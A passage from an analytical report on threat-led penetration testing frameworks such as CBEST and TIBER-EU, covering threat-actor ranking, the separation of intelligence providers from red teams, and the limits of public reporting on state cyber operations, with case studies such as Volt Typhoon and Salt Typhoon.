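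Delays in detection and reporting also distort the bands. If a company publishes its findings three months after discovering an intrusion, the actor is already "inactive" going by the date of the incident. An operation that has run undetected for two years does not count at all. The bands also suit long tests poorly. If CBEST used them, an actor that was "very active" on the first day of the ten-week intelligence phase could be "inactive" by the last.

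Recent activity is still useful information about some adversaries. Criminal gangs break up, so one that has gone quiet may no longer exist. Extortionists also have to contact their victims, which makes their attacks hard to hide. As an invented example, suppose a gang and a state service each carry out ten separate operations in 60 days. If each of the gang's operations has a 50% chance of becoming public in that time, the chance that none does is about 0.1%. If each of the state's operations has a 2% chance, the chance that none does is about 82%. In this example, 60 days of silence is strong evidence that the gang has stopped but almost no evidence that the state service has.

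An actor that nobody has identified is even harder to rank than a rarely seen one, because there is no profile to score. The Bank of England distinguishes threats that analysts have met before from those no one has encountered, and suggests using machine learning to find the latter. Machine learning may help detect an unfamiliar attack on a network, but it does not give a scenario writer an adversary with a motive and a history.

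### How an unseen actor can still qualify

Several rules let a provider include a state service that is rarely seen. The Bank of England's basic standard for a CBEST profile is that the actor might reasonably target the organisation, and a service with no recent incident can still meet it. STAR-FS also allows scenarios about actors that meet "other selection criteria" based on the organisation's requirements. An AI developer could require a scenario about a state trying to steal its model weights, regardless of how that state is ranked.

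A provider can also profile a class of actor, such as the state services of one country. In the illustrative ranking, if any of that country's services had been caught in the last 30 days, the class would score 3 for capability and 3 for activity, and rank above the criminal group, 6 to 5. The provider would be right to include the country, but the incident that raised the score probably involved one of the less careful teams, whose methods may be a poor guide to how the best team works.

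Under TIBER-EU, the ECB has providers rank actors by intent and capability, without an activity score. On the same illustrative scale, a state service with strong intent and high capability would score 6, and a criminal group with equally strong intent but medium capability would score 5. Even without a detected intrusion, a provider can argue that an actor has intent based on political tensions or the value to a government of what the organisation owns.

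The ECB still says that providers drafting scenarios should consider whether the actor has attacked the financial sector or similar systems before. The binding EU regulation requires the report to include scenarios for the profiles with the "highest threat severity scores" (Springlex, *Annex III Content of the targeted threat intelligence report (Article 10(5))*), but the ECB's guidance does not explain how to calculate such a score. A provider could rank by intent and capability, as the ECB advises, or use the STAR-FS method, which would bring back the penalty. The control team can correct for this at the selection stage by considering the actors' sophistication, which the ECB lists as a factor.

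CBEST used to have another safeguard. Under the 2016 guide, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, spent about three weeks reviewing the draft intelligence reports, although the Bank of England noted that not every test needed this. GCHQ then presented its own findings at the validation workshop. With its secret sources, it could have pointed out a state service that public reporting had missed. The Bank of England's 2024 guide no longer lists GCHQ among the workshop's participants. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, still contributes to the Bank's general reviews of completed tests, but these reviews come too late to change the ranking in any of those tests.

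### CERT-EU's alternative

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, has published a threat classification framework that rates activities and actors separately. It gives activities a threat level of High, Medium or Low, based on how urgently the institutions should respond. For example, a state phishing campaign detected at one institution is High, while a worldwide espionage campaign with no apparent focus on the EU is Low.

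The actor's level depends on its recent impact on the institutions and on what CERT-EU calls their ecosystem, which includes the countries and sectors where they work, their partners, and their technology suppliers.

| Actor level | What the actor did in the chosen period |
|---|---|
| Critical | Caused at least one significant incident at an EU institution |
| High | Carried out at least one less serious malicious activity affecting an institution |
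| Medium | Affected two or more elements of the ecosystem |
| Low | Affected exactly one element of the ecosystem |

These definitions do not include capability. If CERT-EU chose a period of 12 months, a state service last seen 400 days ago would not even be ranked Low.

CERT-EU also calculates a numerical threat score, which rises when malicious activity is more frequent, more severe, closer to the institutions and more recent. Old incidents gradually lose weight until they stop counting. This is more refined than the STAR-FS example, where an actor drops a band overnight and an incident 61 days ago counts the same as one ten years ago. An actor that nobody detects still scores low, though. That is reasonable for CERT-EU, which has to decide what defenders should deal with now, but it would be a poor way to choose an adversary for a test many months ahead.

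Other parts of the framework would help a scenario writer more. CERT-EU counts reconnaissance and attackers' preparations as well as successful intrusions, so its records can include an actor that has not yet broken into anything. If analysts cannot link an activity to a known actor, they may assign it to a numbered "unattributed threat actor" and merge that entry with another later. This keeps unattributed intrusions on record, whereas a provider that scores only named groups might not count them toward any actor.

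CERT-EU is much stricter than STAR-FS about evidence. It uses NATO's Admiralty Code, which grades sources from A to F and information from 1 to 6. Its reports include only information that is confirmed or probably true and comes from completely or usually reliable sources, which covers four of the 36 possible combinations. A "possibly true" report from a completely reliable source is excluded, and much of what outsiders learn about the most secretive services may be of that kind. This makes sense for alerts, because a false alarm wastes defenders' time. Weaker evidence is acceptable in a scenario if the provider shows its grade, since the red team can still learn something about the defences even if the actor turns out to be the wrong one.

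CERT-EU also separates the likelihood of an event from the analysts' confidence in their judgement. A provider could likewise write that a state service is likely to target an AI developer's weights, but with low confidence because the evidence is old. A severity score of 4 would not show that distinction.

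## Why is the threat intelligence provider kept separate from the red team?

The threat intelligence provider has a lot of discretion when it ranks adversaries. It decides how much weight to give capability, whether to include a state service that nobody has caught recently, and how far a scenario should go beyond the evidence. Those decisions shape the rest of the test, so the frameworks restrict who may make them.

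The rules separate the intelligence provider from the organisation it studies, the red team from the organisation it attacks, and the two providers from each other. These separations are not equally strict, and European law lets one company be both intelligence provider and red team.

### Outsiders for the intelligence, and usually for the attack

Under TIBER-EU and EU law, the intelligence provider always comes from outside the organisation being tested. The European Commission defines it as experts whom the organisation contracts for each test and who belong neither to the organisation nor to an IT company in the same corporate group.

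DORA lets firms use their own staff as red team testers. The European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, called this an important divergence from TIBER-EU in their *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards specifying elements related to threat led penetration tests* (2023), because TIBER-EU then accepted only outside testers. The ECB has since added internal testers to TIBER-EU as an exception that the test manager must approve, but it still "strongly encourages" organisations to hire outsiders. It expects outsiders to bring a fresh view and perhaps more resources and newer skills, whereas the organisation's own staff already know what its defences can detect. No organisation may use internal testers for three tests in a row, and the large banks that the ECB supervises directly may not use them at all.

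The European Supervisory Authorities count the use of an external threat intelligence provider among the safeguards on internal testers. An organisation can therefore use its own staff to carry out the simulated attack, but an external provider must describe the adversary those staff imitate.

CBEST requires outside companies for both jobs, and the Bank of England must accredit them. Each company must belong to CREST, the security testers' body, follow its enforceable code of conduct, and employ people who have passed the relevant CREST examinations. CREST has one certificate for threat intelligence managers and two for the red team, one for the manager of a simulated attack and one for the specialist who carries it out. These certified people sign off all the main activities and documents.

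TIBER-EU has no equivalent register of approved companies. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025), the control team checks references, certificates, insurance and CVs, and shows the evidence to the test manager. The ECB does not recommend particular red team certificates, because the available certificates change over time. It suggests asking whether the exam was practical or only multiple-choice, and whether anyone supervised it.

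| Separation | CBEST | TIBER-EU and EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence provider from the organisation | Accredited outside company | Always external |
| Red team from the organisation | Accredited outside company | TIBER-EU strongly encourages outsiders; internal testers need approval |
| Intelligence provider from the red team | Separate roles and certificates; no explicit rule on one company doing both | One company may do both with separate staff |

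### One company, two teams

The ECB's procurement guidance allows an organisation to buy threat intelligence and red teaming from one company if separate teams deliver them. The company must guarantee a "strict separation" between the teams, and the red team may not unduly influence the intelligence report before the handover.

The Commission sets similar conditions in law. Intelligence staff must be separate from the company's testers and may not report to them. The testers must also be separate from the intelligence staff, but no clause forbids them to report to those staff. This suggests the drafters worried more about testers influencing the intelligence than about analysts influencing the attack. Before signing the contracts, the control team must send the authority evidence that both providers comply, and the authority can stop it from hiring them.

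The regulation does not define "separated". A company could probably put both teams under the same director without breaking the rule, although that director would want a smooth attack and a satisfied client. A control team considering such a company could ask who sets each team's priorities, when the testers can first see the draft report, and whether the testers' manager influences the analysts' pay.

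The law also allows an exception when an organisation cannot find providers that meet every condition. The organisation may then hire others, as long as it takes measures against the resulting risks and records them. Separation of staff is one of the conditions it can set aside. The Commission expects the organisation to show that suitable providers were unavailable, and the authority can still refuse.

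CBEST is less clear. The Bank of England's 2024 guide describes each provider as "an independent company" hired by the organisation, which could mean that the two must be independent of each other, or only that each must be independent of the organisation. A company whose staff held both sets of certificates might therefore qualify for both roles.

### Conflicts of interest

Suppose a company that runs a bank's security monitoring also offers to write the bank's threat scenarios. It knows which attacks its monitoring catches, and building scenarios around those attacks would make its main business look good. It would also have to hide the test from its own monitoring staff, who are part of the blue team.

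The Commission bars the intelligence staff on a test from doing blue team work for the organisation at the same time. The ECB finds a conflict of interest where a provider's current or earlier services create "secondary interests" that might unduly influence its judgement. The organisation can still hire a company that once had such a conflict if both can show that it has ended. Otherwise, the test manager may object. The ECB says the provider's report requires an unbiased and independent view of the organisation and the threats to it.

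Its definition does not cover future sales. A company that hopes to sell the organisation a monitoring subscription after the test has a reason to describe an alarming adversary, even if the two have never worked together. A more basic problem is that the organisation chooses and pays both providers.

CBEST requires providers to tell the regulator if they suspect the organisation of manipulating the test, for example by excluding vulnerable systems, warning its defenders or pressing for a favourable result. The organisation must tell CREST if a provider manipulates the test.

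The ECB highly recommends changing providers for every test, mainly to get a fresh outlook and different methods. Rotation also makes it harder for a provider to become too comfortable with a client. But the organisation may give the new provider the intelligence reports from earlier tests, which contain the previous provider's assumptions.

### Reasons for separating the two providers

The frameworks state the rules on separating the providers more fully than the reasons for them. One likely reason is that testers would otherwise choose adversaries that suit their tools. A red team that specialises in phishing will naturally think of groups that phish. Simulating an adversary that recruits employees would mean unfamiliar work, awkward permissions and a greater risk of having little to show after 12 weeks. Even honest testers could find the convenient adversary more plausible. The ECB's ban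 on undue influence seems to address this problem, although the ECB does not say so explicitly.

The Bank of England wants an evidence base so that the red team can justify the design of its test, and so that validated evidence can support the business case for repairs afterwards. A board paying for those repairs might suspect the testers of choosing an exotic attack to impress it. An intelligence report written before the test can show that real adversaries work in this way. It is reasonable to infer that the evidence is more persuasive when someone other than the red team gathers it, though the Bank does not claim this.

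The two jobs also need different skills. The Commission wants intelligence staff to know how to gather intelligence and to understand geopolitics and the financial sector. Testers need skills such as developing exploits, getting into buildings and manipulating people. The ECB wants intelligence companies to employ people from varied backgrounds, such as government intelligence, law enforcement and finance. These differences are a good reason to have separate people, but not necessarily separate companies. The skills also overlap, since the ECB lists threat intelligence among the red team's skills.

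Finally, each provider can check the other's work. The testers can point out that a proposed attack is impossible in the time available, and the analysts can object that the test plan no longer resembles the adversary. The frameworks describe these exchanges as collaboration, so calling them a check is an interpretation.

The check works better when both sides are willing to object. Two teams from one company share a client and a reputation, and may prefer to settle a disagreement before the client hears of it. Separate companies have less reason to protect each other, unless each hopes the other will recommend it for future work.

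### Where independence can be lost

The testers still have plenty of legitimate influence despite the ban on undue influence. In TIBER-EU, their judgement of feasibility helps decide which scenarios go ahead, and the ECB encourages them to comment on the intelligence report in its final stage. They must in turn consult the intelligence provider on their test plan.

The testers' influence starts earlier in CBEST, where they comment on the first drafts of the intelligence reports to make sure the scenarios can be carried out. They also lead scenario development, so they present a draft plan to the regulator before the provider delivers its final reports.

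This allows the provider to fit the evidence to the attack. If the testers object that a scenario is impractical, the provider may rewrite it, and readers of the final report will not know whether new evidence or convenience prompted the change. The provider could avoid this by logging each change the testers request and the reason for it. In CBEST, the regulator can also investigate for itself, because the Bank of England has organisations agree to supply all drafts on request.

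The intelligence provider has less influence after the handover. In CBEST, the red team consults the provider on the draft test plan but only has to inform it of the final one.

Under the EU rules, the provider can still supply intelligence during the attack and has a say in when the attack phase ends. But changes to the test plan need approval only from the head of the control team and the test managers. TIBER-EU does not require the provider's agreement even to turn an ordinary scenario into scenario X, the one that may depart from the intelligence. The attack could therefore become less like the adversary's without the provider's consent.

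### Lost detail, cost and exposure

When the threat intelligence provider and the red team are separate, information can get lost at the handover. For example, an analyst might know that a group tends to abandon an intrusion after the first sign of discovery, but leave this out of a report organised around attack steps. The red team would then continue where the real group would have stopped.

The frameworks try to prevent such losses through meetings. The Commission calls it essential for the provider to explain its report and scenarios to the testers in detail before the attack starts. CBEST's intelligence workshop gives them a similar chance to talk. More contact preserves more detail but gives the testers more chances to influence the intelligence. Long conversations are safest after the handover, when the authority has already approved the choice of adversary.

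Using separate staff adds little expense, since the two jobs need different expertise anyway and the EU's minimum team sizes apply even if one company employs everyone. Using separate companies means two tenders, two contracts and two sets of insurance, as well as more coordination for a small control team.

Hiring a second company also means that more people outside the organisation know about the test and hold sensitive information. The Commission tells control teams to assess this risk, and the ECB warns that a provider's intelligence could endanger the organisation if it fell into the wrong hands. The danger is greater if the expected adversary is a top-tier state actor. A report on the best ways to reach an AI developer's model weights would be worth stealing, and a small intelligence company might be an easier target than the developer. Hiring one company for both jobs would give a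 state service fewer companies to target.

### The shortage of providers

The most practical objection is that there may not be enough qualified companies. When the European Supervisory Authorities consulted on their draft rules from December 2023 to March 2024, they asked whether the requirements for providers were appropriate and whether years of experience were a good measure of quality.

They received 111 responses from across the financial sector, which the Commission summarised in an explanatory memorandum in the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025). Respondents seemed "very concerned" about the requirements for testers and intelligence providers, and mostly considered them too strict for a market with so few suppliers. The responses covered the whole draft, and the memorandum does not give the number that raised this complaint. Financial firms also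 benefit from cheaper and simpler tests, but they may still be right about the market.

The authorities then made the criteria on past experience more flexible, on condition that organisations manage the resulting risks. The final regulation still sets minimum experience, including two years for team members below the manager. It also requires three references for the intelligence provider and five for outside testers.

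The preamble to the final regulation adds a sentence that was not in the corresponding passage of the 2023 draft, saying that staff should be "adequately separated" where both providers belong to the same company. The new sentence makes clear that organisations may use a single supplier, which helps when there are few to choose from, although the memorandum does not link it to the shortage.

Intelligence providers can also meet the reference requirements more easily now. According to Mondaq's *ECB releases procurement guidelines for selecting service providers in cyber resilience testing*, the ECB's earlier guidelines required at least three references from red team tests based on threat intelligence. The current rules accept intelligence work for penetration tests and red team tests more generally. This lets more companies qualify, but some of them may never have worked on a threat-led test.

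The independence rules further reduce the supply of providers. A large bank may already buy security services from several of the companies that could test it, and any of those contracts might create a conflict of interest. If the bank follows the ECB's advice to change providers for every test, it also cannot use the companies from its last test. Using one company for both threat intelligence and red teaming helps only if it has enough people, including replacements, to staff two separate teams.

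### When neither provider knows much about the adversary

Much of the case for separation depends on the intelligence provider knowing things about the adversary that the red team does not. The provider usually has such knowledge when the adversary is a criminal gang with a long record. If the adversary is a top-tier state actor that seldom leaves public traces, both companies may rely on the same few reports.

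A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers rely on the same sources. Suppose each would catch half of the false claims in a draft. If they have different sources and make unrelated mistakes, together they would miss only a quarter. But if they both check the draft against the same mistaken report, neither will catch the errors that come from it.

The evidence is also weaker. The provider may be able to show that a state wants what the organisation owns, but not how the state's best operators would get it. After the test, the board will have to decide whether repairs are justified based more on what the red team managed to do and the value of the target than on the adversary's past attacks.

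When there is little evidence of how a state attacks, the testers' preferences are harder to control. Everyone may agree on which state to imitate, but someone still has to choose how to get in and how to avoid detection. If the provider cannot document how the state does these things, the testers will probably choose methods they already know. The resulting attack might be excellent, but it would show what the red team can do while being labelled as the state's. Separating the provider from the red team cannot prevent this by itself, but it can show where it has happened if the provider refuses to present the testers' ideas as intelligence and marks them as hypothetical, as Norges Bank requires for techniques without supporting evidence.

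The red team might be the better source on technical questions. The ECB suggests asking testing companies whether they have published vulnerabilities and developed their own tools, and it wants red teams able to "mimic a nation state actor". People who do such research may have a better idea of what an undetected intelligence service could do than analysts who study operations that were caught. The analysts would still be more useful on the state's motives, how much risk of exposure it would accept and whom it might try to recruit.

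A strict barrier before the handover would exclude the testers' knowledge when the provider most needs it. The provider could instead begin alone and record what the state wants, what would deter it and what the evidence supports. The testers could then propose methods to fill the gaps, under their own name. This seems compatible with the ECB's rule, because the testers would contribute openly and could not change the provider's conclusions.

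An AI developer that adopted the method voluntarily would have to enforce the separation itself, since no financial authority would approve its providers. Its security staff may know more than an outside intelligence provider about who has been attacking the company, because they may have seen attempted intrusions that never became public. The ECB encourages providers to work with an organisation's internal threat intelligence team, provided that the control team protects the secrecy of the test. The developer would still need the outside provider to judge the staff's evidence independently, because the same staff may be responsible for the defences under test.

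## How much do public sources reveal about top-tier state operators?

Apart from what its client's staff have seen, an outside provider has to learn about a state attacker mostly from published material, such as security companies' reports, government advisories, indictments, leaks and journalism. A scenario needs at least a motive, an access route, a way for the attacker to stay inside (persistence) and an objective. Several operations by very capable services have become public, and they show roughly how much of this an outsider can learn even after the fact.

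### Six operations that came to light

In February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a group it named the Equation Group, whose activity it traced back to at least 2001. Kaspersky named no country, but most researchers link the group to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of the group's tools rewrote hard drive firmware, so the infection survived even if the owner wiped the disk. In another case, scientists who had attended a conference in Houston received an infected disc of conference material. Public sources don't show how the group reached most of its several hundred victims or what it copied from them.

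Kaspersky found Operation Triangulation on its own employees' iPhones in 2023, after noticing odd traffic on the company's Wi-Fi. The oldest traces dated from 2019. The attackers sent a hidden message that exploited previously unknown flaws without the owner touching the phone, then loaded spyware that recorded sound and copied photos and location data. The spyware ran only in memory, so a restart removed it and the attackers had to infect the phone again. Kaspersky did not say who was responsible. Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed US intelligence and accused Apple of helping, which Apple denied. If the FSB was right, the same country also ran an operation that could survive a wiped disk, and a provider could hardly have predicted Triangulation from that operation.

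Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a Chinese espionage group that read email at 22 organisations in 2023, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The State Department noticed after about a month, partly because it paid for more detailed logs than most of Microsoft's customers had. The group had forged login credentials with a signing key stolen from Microsoft. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported that Microsoft still did not know how or when the key was stolen. Outsiders therefore know almost to the day when the operation ended, but not how the group got the key that made it possible.

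Microsoft and several governments disclosed Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, in May 2023. It gets into utilities, transport and communications companies through internet-facing devices, then uses stolen accounts and the administrators' own tools. In 2024 US agencies said it had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. Little of what it took had intelligence value, so the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. This motive is close to the one in the Bank of England's high-frequency trading example.

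US authorities broke up a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its traffic, but this stopped the group only briefly. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the group had used a rapidly changing series of hijacked devices, called "Silent Train", to infiltrate hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. A provider that relied on the advisories of 2023 and 2024 would have described infrastructure the group had since replaced.

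Salt Typhoon, also Chinese, broke into telephone companies. News reports exposed it in autumn 2024, and agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory in August 2025 that traced the activity back to at least 2021. The group collected call records and reached the systems that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The agencies had seen it exploit known flaws in network equipment but no previously unknown ones. How it first entered many of the networks is still unclear. Details of its infrastructure are still emerging. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that congressional investigators found a Chinese state-owned company's network on the routes to the group's servers.

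The most detailed record from 2026 exists because the operators were careless. Operation ShadowCloud, which Kaspersky first described in November, spied on governments in Asia and Africa. Its operators controlled their malware through public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a history of every change. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Commit History Exposes 80,409 Espionage Commands From Chinese-Speaking Hackers* (2026), the security company Apiiro used that history to recover two years of commands to victims in 23 countries. The operators had asked for 2,902 different files, mostly about government and defence or from mailboxes and messaging apps.

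Even this log has gaps. In November the operators sent a victim's mail server an exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in June, but Apiiro could not tell whether the exploit ran or whether the server already had the fix. The log also records only commands to malware already in place, so it alone cannot show how the operators first got in. ShadowCloud is also a doubtful example of a top-tier operation. Apiiro describes the operators as Chinese-speaking but does not name a state service, and a service running an operation at the top of RAND's scale would probably not leave its orders on a public website for two years.

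| Operation | Who found it | How long it had run | What became known | What stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation Group (linked to the US) | Kaspersky, 2015 | At least 14 years | Persistence, tools, one access route | Most access routes; what it copied |
| Operation Triangulation (Russia blames the US) | Kaspersky, 2023 | About 4 years | Access route, tools, data collected | Who ran it |
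| Storm-0558 (China) | US State Department, 2023 | About 1 month | Access to mailboxes, victims, objective | How it obtained the key |
| Volt Typhoon (China) | Microsoft and government agencies, 2023 | At least 5 years at some victims | Access route, persistence, probable motive | The full list of victims |
| Salt Typhoon (China) | US investigators, 2024 | About 3 years or more | Objective, much of its method | First entry to many networks |
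| ShadowCloud (Chinese-speaking operators) | Kaspersky and Apiiro, 2026 | About 2 years | Commands, files requested, tools | Whether an exploit worked; any link to a state service |

### Time to discovery

Investigators often cannot tell how an intruder got in because organisations delete old logs. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. Across all cases, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before discovery. For espionage the median was 122 days, and intrusions using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so an investigator who arrives on day 400 has no logs from the first 310 days, including the break-in. BRICKSTORM also runs on network appliances that cannot run ordinary security software, so it leaves few other traces.

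A larger study gives a similar picture of espionage. For *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025) collected 1,509 public reports on APT campaigns from 2014 to 2023 and extracted the main facts with a language model and pattern-matching software. Only 235 reports (15.6%) contained dates precise enough to measure a campaign's duration. Half of the campaigns measured lasted 137 days or less. The longest, Project Sauron, ran for 1,766 days from June 2011 to April 2016, and the paper lists its operator as a suspected American group.

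Both medians leave out operations that nobody has discovered. Suppose a state service runs ten operations, each of which would last three years if undetected, and victims notice four of them in under five months. The published median would be under five months, although the other six operations lasted three years. These figures are therefore better read as the time it takes to detect the operations that get detected, and a provider that based a scenario's timetable on them would probably make its state actor work too fast.

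### What security companies can see

A security company learns mainly about attacks on its own customers. Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation because the attackers targeted Kaspersky itself, and the State Department detected Storm-0558 because it had paid for better logs. Otherwise, both operations might have run much longer.

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) measured the overlap between two leading vendors of threat intelligence. Such services cost $100,000 or more a year and their licences normally keep researchers out, but one member of the team was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. The team examined 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018. Indicators are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, web domains and digital fingerprints of malicious files. The vendors claimed to track 22 threat actors in common. For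 these actors, the average overlap was 2.8% for addresses, 4.0% for domains and 2.5% for files, and the highest for any one actor was 21%.

The overlap between two vendors' threat indicators gives a rough idea of how much both missed. In a five-month comparison from 2018, 13% of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second's list, and 1.3% of the second's appeared in the first's. If the vendors had found their indicators independently, the second would have seen about 13% of all indicators and the first about 1.3%, or about 14% together. The true share could be higher, because vendors with different customers would overlap less than chance predicts, or lower, because both probably catch the same careless attackers.

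The result is a bigger problem for network defenders than for scenario writers. Attackers change addresses and files constantly, so two vendors could hold entirely different indicators and still describe the same methods. Scenarios need descriptions of methods, which the study did not compare across vendors.

Other assessments of threat intelligence are also critical. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li et al., 2019) measured a broad range of public and commercial feeds and found "significant limitations" in using them for their stated purposes. In 2016 the Bank of England called commercial threat intelligence a relatively immature discipline compared with government threat intelligence, and said that quality varied considerably between providers.

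Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence and found that they mostly wanted to save their analysts' time. They preferred small, well-edited feeds with few false alarms, and worried much less about missing threats. A vendor that spent heavily on finding rare state operators might therefore win few extra customers.

Sharing information can help with common threats. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large sharing community and found that existing abuse detection systems had already flagged only 25.1% of the COVID-19-related domains on its list when it added them, compared with 58.4% of all domains on the list. But a fraudulent website reaches thousands of people who can report it, whereas a state service that attacks a handful of organisations, with new infrastructure for each, leaves a community very little to share.

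### What companies and victims choose to publish

Security companies also publish only a selection of what they know. ESET (2026) described the operations in its public report for April to September 2026 as "only a subset" of what its paying customers receive. Companies use the free reports to help sell the paid ones, and this affects which attacks they include in the free reports.

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay tested this effect in *A tale of two cybers* (2020). They expected companies to favour unusual techniques, prominent victims, and adversaries that worry their mostly North American customers. They therefore looked at civil society groups such as charities, activists and journalists, which score badly on these criteria and can seldom afford security services. They collected public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 by companies and 71 by independent research centres. Only 82 of the company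 reports (13%) mentioned threats to civil society, and 22 made them the main subject.

The clearest example is APT28, a group in Russian military intelligence. Companies published 57 reports about it, of which 15 mentioned civil society. But Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one phishing campaign linked to APT28, just behind governments at 24%.

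The researchers acknowledge that the independent centres are not a neutral basis for comparison, because the centres look for attacks on civil society. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, whose work is part of the comparison. Bouwman and colleagues found that civil society was the third most covered sector in the paid reports they studied. This suggests that companies see many of these attacks but leave them out of their free publications, although the two studies counted coverage differently.

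This bias distorts which methods appear in the public record, but it doesn't keep top-tier states out of it, because a company that catches one has every reason to announce it. An analyst at a prominent firm told Maschmeyer and colleagues that a public report needs something unique, such as a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. If the state that used the zero-day also got into five other organisations with stolen passwords, those intrusions might never be reported publicly. A provider that compiles a state's techniques from public reports will therefore tend to get too many exotic ones and too few ordinary ones. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that a "significant chunk" of the activity that might threaten an organisation is missing from public reports.

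Public reports also cover some countries' operations far more than others'. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues counted 62 Chinese campaigns against the United States, 31 times the number of American campaigns against China. China does attack American targets often, but much of the gap may arise because most threat intelligence firms are in North America. A provider whose client mainly fears China or Russia would therefore have far more public material to use than one whose client fears an American or allied service.

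Victims and governments hold back detail as well. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues found that only 8.7% of reports included rules for detecting the malware. They suggest this may be due to confidentiality agreements, continuing investigations and the fear of helping attackers adapt. They also warn that victims' reluctance and national security can distort the dates in reports. When governments do disclose an attack, they may name the victims and the suspect first. According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), US officials told the *New York Times* that hackers linked to China had most likely used an open-source AI tool to break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. A provider could cite that as evidence of intent within a day, but it would need the technical findings to write an attack path.

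### Leaks, indictments and official advisories

Leaks of the operators' own tools and files are another public source, besides security companies. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that researchers traced to the Equation Group, including exploits that outside analysts had never caught in use. In 2024 somebody posted internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government clients. The files included staff chats, price lists and customer names, from which a provider can learn how a state buys access and what it will pay. Neither leak reveals much about the current methods of top-tier operators, because the Shadow Brokers' tools were several years old and i-Soon was a contractor with modest resources.

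Indictments can describe state operators in detail. When US prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers in 2018 over the theft of Democratic Party emails, they named the officers and their units and described how they stole passwords. They also listed phrases that the officers had searched for online before publishing a statement in English. Prosecutors have to give enough detail to support the charges, so an indictment may include details that an advisory would leave out. Prosecutors can also draw on government sources that no commercial provider has.

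Joint advisories may be the most useful documents for a scenario writer. They combine evidence from many victims and several governments, and they usually map the attackers' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a mapping that CBEST and TIBER-EU scenarios need. Company reports rarely include this mapping. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues found ATT&CK identifiers in only 11.6% of the reports they collected, partly because MITRE did not publish the catalogue until 2015. For the rest, the provider has to work out the mapping from the text.

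The public record may also be better than it looks, because elite services often use ordinary techniques when these are good enough. In 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, told a security conference that state hackers relied on zero-days less than people thought, because easier and less risky routes were usually available. Salt Typhoon accomplished a lot with known flaws, and Volt Typhoon with the victims' own software. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues found zero-days in 204 of the 1,509 reports they examined, or 13.5%.

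That figure probably understates how often the best operators use zero-days. In a smaller set of 62 reports that gave both dates and specific flaws, 67 of the 128 flaws became public only during or after the campaign, so the researchers counted them as zero-days. That count may be too high, because a group could have started using a flaw after its publication, partway through a long campaign. Both figures also cover only detected operations. They support a scenario in which a state uses ordinary methods against an ordinary target, but they are weak evidence of what the same state would use against a well-defended target it badly wanted, which is the case RAND's highest attacker level describes.

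### Which parts of a scenario a provider can fill in

The objective is the easiest part of a scenario to support, because investigators can often see what an intruder took or tried to reach. The ShadowCloud log shows the requests, and the targets of Storm-0558 and Salt Typhoon were fairly clear when those cases became public. A provider could name a plausible objective for an equally capable service attacking a similar organisation, and cite real cases. This evidence can also be missing for years, as it was with the Equation Group.

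Public sources reveal much more about a state's general motives than about the specific orders its operators receive. Analysts usually infer motive from a pattern of victims. ESET linked a series of attacks on Taiwanese semiconductor companies to China's long-running interest in industrial espionage, and US agencies worked out Volt Typhoon's purpose largely from what the group did not steal. Such inferences are good enough for a scenario's opening, as long as the provider presents them as inferences. Because motive shapes so much of the rest of the plan, a provider might reasonably want two independent cases supporting a motive before relying on it.

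Public sources are a better guide to these operators' general style of persistence than to their exact procedures. Several of these operations stayed hidden for years, and the Volt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM operations both took advantage of network devices that defenders rarely watch. A red team can imitate patience, a preference for the victim's own tools and a habit of staying off monitored machines, but specific methods go out of date quickly. Volt Typhoon changed its infrastructure after the US crackdown, and ShadowCloud's operators attacked a new victim in the Philippines on 23 November 2026, after Kaspersky had exposed them.

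Public sources reveal least about how top-tier operators first get in. For three of the six operations above (Equation Group, Storm-0558 and Salt Typhoon), investigators lack all or part of the first step. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues could extract an initial route from 78.6% of their reports, most often malicious documents and targeted phishing emails, but those reports cover hundreds of groups of very uneven skill, and the extraction was imperfect.

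Public sources still offer good examples to borrow. *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November 2026, attackers linked to a group that Western governments assign to Russian foreign intelligence used hacked websites and another company's analytics script to reach visitors' phones. A provider could base a supplier scenario on that case, and use other cases to justify scenarios that start with a network device, a stolen credential or an infected disc. But for a top-tier service, the public record gives no sound basis for saying which of these is most likely.

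## What is publicly known about state operators targeting AI developers?

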